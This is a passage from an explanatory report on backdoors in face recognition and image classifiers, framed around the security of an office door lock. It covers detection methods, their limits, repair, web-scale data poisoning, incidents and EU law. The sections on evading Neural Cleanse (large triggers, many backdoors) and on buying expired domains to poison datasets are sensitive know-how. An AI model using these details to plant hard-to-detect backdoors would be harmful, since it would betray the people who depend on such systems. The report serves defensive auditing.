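Neural Cleanse relies on the fact that a backdoor can shrink the pattern needed to change a classifier's output. To make a clean face classifier identify everyone as Alice, a pattern normally has to change a large part of each picture. If someone has trained the classifier to output "Alice" whenever a picture contains a small white square, a pattern the size of that square is enough.

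For each label t, the program looks for the mask m and the pattern d that give the lowest average value, over a set of clean photos, of

L(f((1 − m)·x + m·d), t) + λ·|m|

The part inside f( ) is the stamping formula described at the start, and L measures how far the model's answer is from t. The size |m| is the sum of the mask's values. Each value can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the program can fade a pixel in or out gradually. Sixteen fully covered pixels and 32 half-covered ones both give a size of 16. The program adjusts λ, the penalty on size, so that the pattern still works on more than 99% of the photos.

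The program repeats the search for every label and compares the sizes. Suppose a classifier knows seven people, and their patterns have sizes of 25, 85, 90, 100, 105, 110 and 120. The median is 100. The distances from the median are 75, 15, 10, 0, 5, 10 and 20, and the median of these distances is 10. The first person's anomaly index is then

75 / (1.4826 × 10) ≈ 5.1

The constant 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The program flags any label with an unusually small pattern and an index above 2. Here it flags only the first person, since the next smallest pattern has an index of about 1.

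Wang, Yao and colleagues tried this on six backdoored classifiers. All six had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts stayed below 2. One of the classifiers recognised 1,283 people and had a backdoor for a white square of 25 pixels, about 1% of the image. The search recovered a pattern of size 22.8 in the same place, with an index of 3.9. It took 14.6 seconds per person, or 5.2 hours on one graphics card. A quicker version finished the search only for the 100 people whose early results looked most suspicious and 100 others chosen at random, and it found the target in 1.3 hours.

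In the same classifier, the full search wrongly flagged 23 other people. Wang, Yao and colleagues don't regard this as a problem, because repairing the extra labels reduced accuracy by less than 1%. But only one of the 24 flagged names was right, which would matter to someone trying to learn whom the attacker planned to impersonate. If the sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 of 1,283 innocent names would fall below the cutoff by chance. Yet the program flagged nobody in the clean version of the classifier, so planting the backdoor may have made some other names easier to reach too.

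### Backdoors that the search misses

An attacker can evade the size comparison by using a large trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues enlarged the white square used as the trigger in a classifier of 43 traffic signs. Once the square was more than 14 pixels wide on a 32-pixel-wide image, its recovered pattern no longer stood out. The limit was higher for classifiers with more labels. In the classifier of 1,283 people, the search still detected squares that covered 39% of the image.

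An attacker can also evade detection by planting many backdoors, because small patterns are then no longer unusual. In the traffic-sign classifier, the anomaly index became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 labels had a backdoor. The individual searches still recovered patterns that looked like the triggers, so a person who examined those patterns might have noticed the backdoors that the index missed.

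The program has to search every pair of labels to find a backdoor that works on only one class. For a model that recognizes 1,283 people, that is about 1.6 million searches, which would take 278 days at 14.6 seconds each. Wang, Yao and colleagues found such a backdoor in a model that classifies the ten digits, and suggested that searching groups of labels at once would eliminate most of the search time for larger models.

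The search can also fail on the small patches it was designed for. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that it sometimes gets stuck on a poor solution and misses the patch. In other cases it finds a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody poisoned. One pattern recovered for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane, so it was reasonable for the model to classify it as one.

### Why the method doesn't fit the office lock

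Neural Cleanse needs a list of labels because it searches for a pattern for each label, then judges whether that pattern's size is normal by comparing it with the sizes for the other labels. The lock's extractor has no labels. The office could search for a pattern that makes different people match, but it would get only one size, which it could compare only with results from clean extractors of the same design.

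It could instead build a classifier on top of the extractor, with one label for each employee, but an experiment in *BadEncoder* (2021) suggests that this may not help. The attack plants a backdoor in a general image encoder, which Neural Cleanse can't examine directly, so the researchers ran Neural Cleanse on classifiers they had built on top of the backdoored encoder. Neural Cleanse missed all of the backdoors, with an anomaly index below 2 every time. An all-to-one backdoor in a face extractor might be even harder to find this way, because it moves faces towards someone in the training set who probably isn't an employee.

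The supplier is in a better position because, before it removes the extractor's final layer, it could run the search for every person in the training set, including the one whose name is on the poisoned photos. With 10,000 people, the search would take about 41 hours at the speed given above, and the supplier would still have to rule out the false alarms.

### Searching for hats and sunglasses

A guard can't tell what to look for from a recovered pattern of scattered pixels. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) searched for triggers that a person could wear. They planted 50 backdoors in closed-set face classifiers, each triggered by a different hat, bow tie, fake moustache, mask or pair of sunglasses, and another ten that each required two accessories at once.

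Their program computes a rough pattern for the target person, much as Neural Cleanse does, with an added penalty on edges so that the pattern forms solid shapes instead of scattered dots. For each accessory in a catalogue of 50 from the internet, the program then finds the position and size that best match the pattern. It pastes the accessory there on test photos and counts how often the classifier labels them as the target. The catalogue contained objects similar to the attacker's but not identical, such as a different model of red sunglasses.

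Raj and colleagues compared this with a brute-force search that pastes every object at many positions and sizes. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the top five suggestions included an object of the right kind and colour.

| Test | Guided search | Brute force |
|---|---|---|
| One accessory | 74 | 56 |
| One accessory, with 101 unrelated objects added to the catalogue | 68 | 38 |
| Two accessories together | 20 | 0 |

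The guided search often found something that fooled the classifier even when it didn't find the right object. For the backdoors that needed two accessories, its suggestions worked on an average of 89% of photos. That is enough to show that a classifier has a weakness, but it could lead a guard to look for the wrong accessory.

In these tests, Raj and colleagues gave the program the identity of the person the attacker wanted to impersonate. They also ran a harder test, in which the program had to determine whether a classifier had a backdoor at all. They used ten backdoored classifiers and ten clean ones, and the program raised an alarm if any accessory worked on more than 80% of photos. It detected 94% of the backdoored classifiers but also raised an alarm for half of the clean ones. (The 94% is odd, because a share of ten classifiers should be a multiple of 10%.) Raj and colleagues suggest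 that the clean classifiers had picked up accidental backdoors, but still count these alarms as false.

With the 5% prior probability of a backdoor used earlier, an alarm from this program would raise the probability to

(0.05 × 0.94) / (0.05 × 0.94 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 9%

If there were no alarm, it would fall to about 0.6%. So the program would be more useful for clearing a classifier than for accusing a supplier, at least if the trigger resembles something in the catalogue. Both figures are rough because there were so few classifiers. All the accessories were also pasted onto the photos digitally, so it's unclear how well the method would identify a real hat in front of a camera.

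### Weight analysis and trigger inversion in TrojAI

The teams in the TrojAI programme mainly used trigger inversion (the kind of search described above) and weight analysis to detect backdoors. In weight analysis, a program looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running any images through the model. The program is often trained on a reference set of clean and backdoored models.

Weight analysis is much faster than trigger inversion, but according to Reese and colleagues, it works best on small models and when testers have a reference set. In large models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out among so many weights. Trigger inversion needs far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially as the models grew in later rounds.

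A detector that learns from a reference set can also easily overfit. If the same testers planted all the backdoors in the set, the detector may learn to recognise their method and miss a backdoor that an attacker planted differently. TrojAI's detectors turned out to be quite specialised. Reese and colleagues report that techniques that worked on image models often failed on language models and took a lot of extra work to adapt. This is only indirect evidence of overfitting to particular triggers, because the models and data changed too. Experiments that change one thing at a time give better evidence.

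The office would struggle to use weight analysis because it has only one extractor and no reference set of clean and backdoored extractors of the same design.

### Planting backdoors to grade defences

To grade a defence, researchers plant a backdoor with a known trigger, apply the defence, and measure the attack success rate and the ordinary accuracy afterwards. The grade depends heavily on which backdoors they plant. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most had set easy tests:

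- About 73% used handwritten digits or the small CIFAR-10 photos, while about 20% used ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection. (The review's conclusion says that the 73% used only the simple sets, but its introduction doesn't.)
- Most of the planted backdoors had visible triggers and wrongly labelled training images. The newest of the five most popular attacks dates from 2021.
- About 58% considered an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to get around it.
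- Fewer than half reported the model's ordinary accuracy, and about 5% reported how long the defence took to run.
- Nine of the 183 measured how well hidden the planted backdoors were.

Abad, Krček and colleagues then tested 16 defences against five attacks, on three sets of images and four network designs. The table shows four of the defences on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos of 100 kinds of object. The first two columns of figures are averages for a poison rate of 5%. The last column shows the accuracy with the defence applied but no attack.

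| Defence | Attack success rate (%) | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy without an attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBD | 17.4 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Trap and Replace | 17.9 | 53.3 | 55.3 |
| NAD | 20.5 | 61.8 | 68.3 |
| Spectral Signatures | 79.6 | 55.0 | 69.1 |

AIBD would rank first on attack success rate alone, but the classifier it leaves gets 97 out of 100 pictures wrong. The last column matters to a buyer because they will usually apply the defence to a clean model.

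A defence's results on one set of images were a poor predictor of its results on another. A defence called Metasift reduced accuracy to about 12% on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet it was the only one that worked well, with an accuracy of about 71% and attack success rates of at most 0.7%. NAD was the best overall on CIFAR-100 but severely damaged accuracy on ImageNet. Three defences had nearly the same attack success rate on every set of images, but this was not a sign of reliability, because on ImageNet two of them reduced accuracy to almost zero and the third failed to run.

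The researchers used each defence's default settings, which they acknowledge probably made some defences look worse than they are. Default settings still reflect real use fairly well, because a company that doesn't know what backdoor is in its model can't tune the settings for it.

The researchers also ran Neural Cleanse and two other detectors on groups of ten poisoned models. The detectors found small-patch backdoors in several network designs but missed those planted by Narcissus, a clean-label attack that uses a computed pattern. The researchers mention only poisoned models in this test, so a detector that flagged every model would have scored perfectly.

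A supplier that uses planted backdoors to check its own defence should include attacks that the defence wasn't designed for. It should also ask someone who knows how the defence works to try to beat it, and run the defence on clean copies of the model.

### Cleaning the picture instead of checking the model

If the supplier has sealed the weights inside the lock, the office can't run Neural Cleanse or weight analysis. It could instead try to remove triggers from the camera pictures. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes TRIM, a method that does this for image classifiers using only their predictions.

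TRIM first uses a separate model to divide the picture into regions. It skips any region that covers more than a quarter of the picture, since that is probably the main object or the background. It then paints over each remaining region in turn with something plausible and runs the classifier again. If the answer changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. Finally, it paints over all the suspicious regions in the original picture and uses the classifier's answer for the edited picture. It also stores regions it has already checked, which saves time when the same patterns come up again.

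On CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 97.9% to 3.8%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.8%. On ten classes from ImageNet, the average success rate fell from 78.5% to 5.1% and accuracy from 81.6% to 76.8%. One of the five ImageNet attacks had worked only 10.5% of the time without a defence, about the rate expected from guessing, so TRIM had little to remove. TRIM did worst against a trigger that changes with every picture, which still succeeded 16.3% of the time.

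The main tests used triggers of 3 by 3 pixels, so they are weak evidence about patterns that cover a whole face. TRIM would probably leave a sine wave in place, because no small region contains it. Extractors also rely heavily on the eyes and nose, so painting over an employee's eyes could change the lock's answer even without a trigger. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested ordinary objects, so the office would first have to measure how many employees the method locked out.

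TRIM also doesn't establish whether the model has a backdoor, because it can act only when somebody shows the trigger to the camera. But if it kept marking the same odd sticker on different visitors, the office would have a good candidate for a stamped-trigger test.

### What no scan can guarantee

Even a perfect program would find some backdoors hard to detect. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proved how hard the general problem is for a common type of network. The problem is to decide whether

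there is a patch τ such that, for every image x, the model answers t when x carries τ

The patch has a fixed position, and each of its pixels must have one of a limited set of values.

Many hard problems have solutions that are easy to check. A sudoku can take a long time to complete, but anyone can quickly confirm that a finished one is right. Finding a small change that fools a model on one photo is similar, because running the model on the changed photo shows whether the change works. A trigger is harder to confirm, because even a tester who is given the right patch still has to show that it works on every possible image, which is itself a hard problem.

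Computer scientists sort problems like these into levels, called the polynomial hierarchy, according to how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate. Wurm proved that the trigger problem is complete for the second level, meaning it is at least as hard as every other problem on that level. Checking whether a model withstands small changes to a photo is a first-level problem. If the levels are different, as most computer scientists believe, no method can reliably solve the trigger problem by running a first-level checker a manageable number of times.

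A hidden trigger is hard to find because there are so many possible patches. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels, each black or white, can take about 34 million forms, and a patch of 15 by 15 pixels can take about 5 × 10⁶⁷. No search can try that many, so a practical search has to skip nearly all of them and may miss the attacker's.

But the theorem concerns the worst case. Wurm's proof uses networks built to represent logical formulas, and networks trained on photos may be much easier to check. Neural Cleanse found the backdoors in all six of its first test models. The definition is also strict, since a trigger that works on 97% of images doesn't count. So the theorem rules out a fast method that is always right, but doesn't estimate how many real backdoors a detector will miss.

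Wurm also found a possible cause of false alarms. Programs such as Neural Cleanse adjust pixel values smoothly, so they can try values that the real trigger couldn't have. In one small example, no black or white pixel acts as a trigger, but a mid-gray pixel does. A tester can check for this by rounding the recovered pattern to permitted values and trying it again. Impossible pixel values can't explain every false alarm, because clean models also respond to some patterns made of ordinary pixels.

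The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, described earlier, set a different limit, and Wurm points out that neither result implies the other. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that someone can hide a particular backdoor, though only in simple models and under cryptographic assumptions. Wurm's theorem doesn't show that this is possible.

If the office suspects that someone slipped poisoned photos into the supplier's training set, a trigger search is still worth running, because that person didn't control the training itself and couldn't have used this construction. A search that finds nothing doesn't rule out a backdoor planted by the supplier. Repeating the training wouldn't rule one out either if the supplier provided the random numbers, because a dishonest trainer using this construction tampers with them. The numbers would have to come from someone the office trusts.

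### Removing one trigger can leave others working

A backdoor may remain even after the supplier repairs the model so that the trigger found by a search no longer works. Wang, Yao and colleagues saw this in a classifier of 2,622 faces with a square trigger. Neural Cleanse recovered a much smaller pattern in a different part of the picture, which also set off the backdoor. The researchers then switched off 30% of the neurons in one layer, starting with those that responded most to the recovered pattern. The pattern's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's square still worked 87.3% of the time.

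A different repair, briefly retraining the classifier, worked better. The researchers stamped the recovered pattern on some of the training photos and kept the correct labels. This retraining reduced the success rate of the original square to 3.7%. In another test, they planted nine triggers for the same traffic sign. One round of searching and retraining dealt with only one of them, but three rounds reduced the success rates of all nine to below 5%.

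Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that poisoning creates a region inside the model that leads to the attacker's answer, and that many different patterns can push an image into it. To find such patterns, they averaged the difference between the model's internal features for triggered and ordinary images to get a "backdoor direction". They then computed a small change to each image that made the target label more likely and moved the features in that direction.

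They tried these alternative triggers on CIFAR-10 classifiers after two kinds of repair. BAN retrains the model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD trains it to imitate a clean model. The table gives the triggers' success rates, where guessing would give about 10%.

| Planted trigger | Original, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
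| Small patch | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| Warping | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Blended picture | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| Different for each image | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

A tester who tried only the original triggers would have concluded that both repairs had nearly or completely succeeded. But the alternative triggers are weaker evidence of a surviving backdoor than they seem, because the researchers used full access to the model to compute a new one for each image. An attacker can make adversarial examples for a clean model the same way. Before any repair, a standard adversarial attack that ignored the backdoor direction produced the target label up to 100% of the time.

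Abad, Franch and colleagues tested the original triggers on clean classifiers, which never had a backdoor, and found that these triggers did no better than chance. They don't report a result for the alternative triggers. If the same attack also worked 80% of the time on a clean classifier, the table would show only that the repairs hadn't made the models resistant to adversarial examples. The researchers say a single alternative pattern that worked on many images and models would be the strongest evidence for their view, but they leave the search for one to later work.

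Such a pattern would also be more useful to an attacker at the office door, who can't compute a new change to every camera picture. After a repair, the supplier should therefore search again for fixed patches and worn objects, and repeat the search on a clean extractor. If the supplier knows the original trigger, it should test that too, along with versions in other sizes, colours and positions. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, so training a new extractor from scratch is safer than relying on a repair if the supplier has clean training data.

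## How much does a trigger test say about real-world risk?

A trigger test measures how well a backdoor attack would work if somebody tried it. The risk to an office with a face recognition lock, for example, also depends on whether anyone will try and what they could take once inside. Those are usually the hardest parts to estimate, and more trigger tests won't help estimate them.

### Four parts of the risk

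One way to estimate the expected loss from a planted backdoor is to multiply four numbers:

expected loss = P(tampering) × P(working backdoor, given tampering) × P(successful use, given a working backdoor) × harm

The first number is the chance that someone tampers with the supplier's data or model to get into this office. The second is the chance that the tampering creates a working backdoor that gets past the supplier's checks and survives any later retraining. The third is the chance that an insider enrols with the trigger, an attacker shows it to the camera, the lock opens and nobody notices. The harm is the loss from the break-in.

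A planted-backdoor test estimates the second number. A physical test on the complete lock estimates part of the third, because it measures how often the door opens but not whether a receptionist would be suspicious of a sticky note on someone's face. Neither test helps estimate the first or last number.

The figures in this example are invented. A supplier poisons ten isolated copies of its model, and nine learn the backdoor and pass the supplier's checks, so the second number is 0.9. The office estimates the third number at 0.3 after trying the trigger at the door and making a guess about its receptionist. A break-in would cost $200,000.

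| Chance of tampering | Chance of a break-in | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 37 | $5,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,700 | $54 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 370,000 | $0.54 |

All three rows use the same test results. In the first row, the office should consider a different lock, while in the last, the expected loss is less than the cost of printing the stickers. A more careful test might halve the third number, which would halve every loss in the table, but the office's guess about tampering could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

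The supplier has more to lose than any one customer, because all its locks contain the same model. If an attacker used the backdoor against 50 offices like this one, the expected loss in the middle row would be $2,700 instead of $54. A supplier with thousands of customers is also a more attractive target. The supplier therefore has a good reason to pay for the expensive tests.

The calculation changes if a pattern opens the installed lock and also works on clean models of the same type. Nobody then has to tamper with anything, so the first two numbers no longer apply. The risk is the chance that someone finds the pattern and uses it successfully, multiplied by the harm. The office should therefore worry more about a printed pattern that opens its own lock than about a backdoor that a supplier planted in a copy.

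### Could someone poison the training data?

Getting altered pictures into a training set can be cheap. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten image collections that are distributed as lists of web addresses, from which developers download the pictures. Once a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

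Three of the ten collections contain faces labelled with names. The table shows how many of their photos were on expired domains, and the minimum share an attacker could have bought for $1,000.

| Collection | Photos | On expired domains (%) | Buyable for $1,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 3.70 | 0.17 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51 | 0.61 |
| PubFig | 60,000 | 6.48 | 0.32 |

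The buyer of a domain can change a picture but not the name attached to it, so these shares are less alarming than they look next to the 0.05% poison rate at which the patch backdoor of Le Roux and colleagues took hold. The successful all-to-one attack put all the triggered photos under one name. To reach 0.05% in a collection the size of VGG Face, an attacker would need 1,300 photos of the same person on domains that happen to be for sale. The $1,000 would buy about 4,400 photos, but probably of many different people.

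The attacker could still put triggered faces under all those different names, but this would resemble the shuffled-names attack described earlier, which did poorly with a patch in a complete system. Le Roux and colleagues also used a poison rate of 5% in their main tests with wrong labels, about 30 times what $1,000 would buy here. Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider can get pictures into a face collection, but it's unclear whether this would be enough to put a backdoor in a door lock.

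"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" describes a test that replaced 1,000 pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, without changing the captions. A CLIP model trained on this copy gave a chosen picture the attacker's label 60% of the time. That attack has no trigger and affects only the chosen picture, so it is evidence about poisoning in general more than about backdoors.

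Developers can detect swapped pictures with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. If the file is altered, the code changes. FaceScrub and PubFig came with hashes, but nearly all third-party download programs ignored them. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the ten collections adopted the checks the researchers recommended. However, rejecting every changed picture can remove much of a collection. By August 2022, about 183 million of the 408 million pictures in LAION-400M, or 45%, had changed since its release.

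An attacker could also target the model directly. Reese and colleagues describe how the security firm Wiz got into AI platforms run by SAP and Hugging Face and found weaknesses that could have let an intruder alter customers' models. An employee of the supplier wouldn't have to break in. Reese and colleagues mention an intern at ByteDance who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by changing the code.

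These examples show that tampering is possible. They don't help much in estimating whether the chance is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, because they don't show how often it happens.

### Has anyone attacked a real vision system this way?

Nobody appears to have documented a backdoor attack on a deployed vision system. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". Tests of public repository models with TrojAI's detection methods had found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. Some models in one repository contained malicious code, but it was closer to ordinary malware and involved no hidden trigger.

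Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that somebody had already used their expired-domain attack by searching for domains that had changed hands and now returned different images. In one collection of 3.3 million images, they found one such domain, and its new owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M.

That search covered only one way of poisoning data, and it ended in 2022. For LAION-400M, the researchers no longer had the original pictures and had to compare embeddings, so they could have missed a swapped picture that differed only by a small trigger. Still, their result fits the wider pattern. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Carlini (2023) counted about 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning and "almost no 'real' attacks".

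The lack of known cases suggests that backdoor attacks are rare, but victims could easily overlook one. When an all-to-one backdoor opens the office door, the lock records a normal visit by an employee. Staff would probably discover the attack only if something went missing and someone compared the log with the camera pictures. Even if they suspected the model, they might not find the backdoor, since detectors miss many well-hidden ones.

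### How people have fooled face recognition

Criminals have had easier ways to fool face recognition than planting a backdoor. In one case, two people deceived the face recognition service of a Shanghai tax office. *Deepfake results in the theft of $77 million* dates the case to 2020. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* describes how the attackers generated a video of the victim's face and fed it to the service through an app that imitates a camera. They then gained access to the tax system as the victim and sent invoices to supposed clients.

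Some entries in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, are exercises, so it would be a mistake to count every entry as a crime. The biometrics company iProov (2025) describes ATLAS as based on real-world attacks, but one case that PromptRiskDB took from it, *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, was a test in which MITRE's own staff attacked a commercial face identification service. In another, *Live Deepfake Image Injection to Evade Mobile KYC Verification*, researchers used a deepfake video to pass an identity check on a phone. SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) reports that iProov's staff carried out an attack of this kind in a test environment.

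None of these attacks needed a backdoor, access to the supplier, or an accomplice who enrolled with a trigger. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) predicts more attacks with injected video, especially on financial services and cryptocurrency firms, where customers often prove their identity remotely.

Injected video is less of a threat to the office, because the lock has its own camera and an attacker would have to open the device or break into its connection. Holding up a photo, a screen or a mask is much simpler. The office should test its lock against these before it spends money on testing backdoor triggers.

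An attacker who can inject video could also use triggers that printing or lighting would ruin, such as an exact sine wave added to every frame. But they could usually inject a deepfake of an employee instead. The backdoor would help them only if the antispoofer or the extractor rejected the deepfake.

### Why tests can overstate the risk

The highest success rates usually come from triggers that a program pasted onto images, and many of these triggers work less often when they are physical objects photographed by a camera. Testers also tend to assume that the attacker has a lot of control over the training set, and in some of the experiments described earlier they poisoned at least a quarter of it. A training contractor could poison that much, but an outsider adding images to a dataset collected from the web could not.

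The need for an insider also makes all-to-one attacks less worrying for an office than you would expect from their success rates. An employee who is willing to enrol with a sticker on their face could instead let an intruder in by holding the door open. With the backdoor, though, the employee can be somewhere else at the time, and any number of people can use the same trigger. These advantages would matter more at a border gate with no accomplice behind it than at the door of a small company.

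### Why tests can understate it

A trigger test covers only the triggers the tester thought of, so it can miss the one working trigger an attacker needs. The attacker can also adapt to the tests. A burglar who gets five tries at a lock controlled by a vision model might accept a backdoor that works a third of the time, and such a backdoor may be harder to detect.

Reese and colleagues report two experiments with weaker backdoors, both on language models. In one, most detectors did almost as well as they had on strong backdoors. In the other, the testers took four detectors that had scored perfectly and ran them on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The detectors' results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. It's unknown whether detectors would also be less reliable on weaker backdoors in face extractors.

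Tests also leave out some attacks. Le Roux and colleagues studied only impersonation, so their results don't show whether a trigger could help someone avoid recognition. This hardly matters for a lock, which stays shut if it doesn't recognise the visitor, but it would matter a great deal for a camera that looks for banned visitors. They also put a backdoor in only one model at a time, whereas a dishonest supplier of the whole lock could put one in both the antispoofer and the extractor.

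Whether a test overstates or understates the risk depends on the attacker. Published success rates probably exaggerate what an outsider with a few poisoned pictures could do to an office lock. A clean test result probably understates the risk from the supplier, which controls the data, the training and every model in the device.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions poisoning. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning (manipulation of the training data), model poisoning (manipulation of pretrained components) and inputs designed to make a model fail.

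As of December 2026, these requirements don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set two starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some kinds of biometrics;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under the EU product rules listed in Annex I.

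Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. But providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way.

Even then, Article 15 would normally not apply to the office lock. Annex III covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people without their active involvement. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives the example of identifying a suspected burglar from security camera footage. It lists face recognition for secure areas in a company's offices as outside this category, because employees agree to register and deliberately step up to the camera.

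The European Commission's *Recital 17* page explains that systems that control access are exempt because they are likely to have only a minor effect on people's fundamental rights compared with systems that can process many people's faces without their involvement. That reason is unrelated to the lock's security. A backdoor in an exempt lock lets a burglar in just as easily, so the office has to get its protection through the purchase contract.

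Article 15 also doesn't specify how a provider should demonstrate resistance to poisoning. It sets no poison rate, maximum attack success rate or list of triggers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Technical standards should eventually fill in some of the detail, and a system that meets the official ones will be legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements. But according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of these standards, which covers quality management.

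### What existing standards cover

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. This makes it useful for describing the attacker a test is supposed to imitate. For example, a supplier who controls the training calls for a different test from a stranger who can alter 0.1% of the images. The taxonomy does not set a pass mark. NIST says it also discusses possible defences and their limitations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations*, the agency has called on researchers to develop better defences.

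Biometric standards focus on what reaches the system after installation. The FIDO Alliance's rules, described earlier, limit how often a system may accept impostors who show it an object such as a mask or a photo. A European standard, CEN 18099, covers injected video. InsiderPH's *New EU benchmark targets AI threats to KYC systems* (2025) reports that iProov is urging organisations to prefer vendors who have tested against it.

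A lock could do well in both kinds of test and still have a backdoor. A laboratory that tests locks with photos and masks of enrolled people has no reason to enrol someone with a sticky note on their cheek and then check whether the lock opens for a stranger wearing the same note. A buyer who wants that check has to ask for it separately.

### TrojAI's advice to organisations

In their report's summary, Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or a certification body test AI models before using them in critical systems, and that they analyse the risks of each use. They also recommend combining several safeguards instead of relying on one, and say that organisations that depend on AI in critical roles should invest in research on better defences.

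The safeguards they list act on different parts of the risk:

- Careful choice of data sources and checks on where a model came from lower the chance of tampering.
- Ordinary computer security around the model makes it harder for someone to replace or alter it later.
- Filters on the incoming pictures and continuous monitoring for odd behaviour make a trigger harder to use.

Suppliers can also limit what their own staff can change. Reese and colleagues cite Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which keeps replacing its computing environments with fresh ones so that an insider's changes don't last.

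No supplier can do all of this perfectly. IARPA, which ran the programme, considers it impractical to secure or monitor the huge public datasets used to train many models. This is a reason to combine safeguards, since a weak check on the data matters less if someone also tests the finished model.

Most of this advice is for much larger organisations, but the office can follow some of it with little effort. It can ask the supplier where the training photos came from and whether anyone checked them against hashes. It can also occasionally compare the lock's log with the holiday calendar, since an entry under the name of an employee who was abroad that day needs an explanation.

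The office can also reduce the harm without knowing anything about backdoors. If the laptops and the server are behind a second lock, a stranger who gets through the front door can steal less. Adding a PIN to the face check would stop someone who has only a photo of an employee, but it would do little against an all-to-one attack, because the insider could share the PIN along with the sticker.

### What an audit report can claim

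An auditor should claim no more than the type of test supports. The table gives the main cases.

| Result | Fair conclusion | Unsupported conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No printed trigger opened the lock | These triggers failed under these conditions | The lock has no backdoor |
| A printed trigger opened the lock | The lock has a weakness that this trigger exploits | The supplier planted a backdoor |
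| A poisoned copy learned the backdoor and passed the checks | The training process is open to this attack | The installed model is poisoned |
| A trigger search found nothing | The search found no working pattern of this form and size | The model is clean |
| A known trigger stopped working after a repair | This trigger no longer works | The backdoor is gone |

The second row applies only if the auditor also ran the usual comparisons. If the lock admits strangers just as often without the trigger, something other than the trigger is causing the failure.

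For a negative result, the wording might go like this, again with invented figures:

Twenty pairs of volunteers tried six printed triggers on the lock (software version 2.1). For each trigger, one member of the pair enrolled while wearing it, and the other wore it on a later day and tried to enter. None of the 120 attempts opened the door, but a success rate of up to 14% remains possible for any one trigger. The result does not cover other triggers or other software versions.

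The 14% comes from the same calculation as the 1% limit for 300 failures, but with 20 pairs: 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14. Forty different people took part, so the auditor can reasonably treat the pairs as independent. The auditor should also record a hash of the software, if the supplier will provide one, so the office can later check whether the lock still runs the version that passed.

If the office wants an overall risk rating, the auditor should state the assumed chance of tampering next to it and say who chose that figure. It also helps to show the rating with a chance ten times higher and ten times lower, so a manager can see how much the rating depends on a guess. In the invented example, this would change the middle row's expected loss from $54 to $540 or $5.40.
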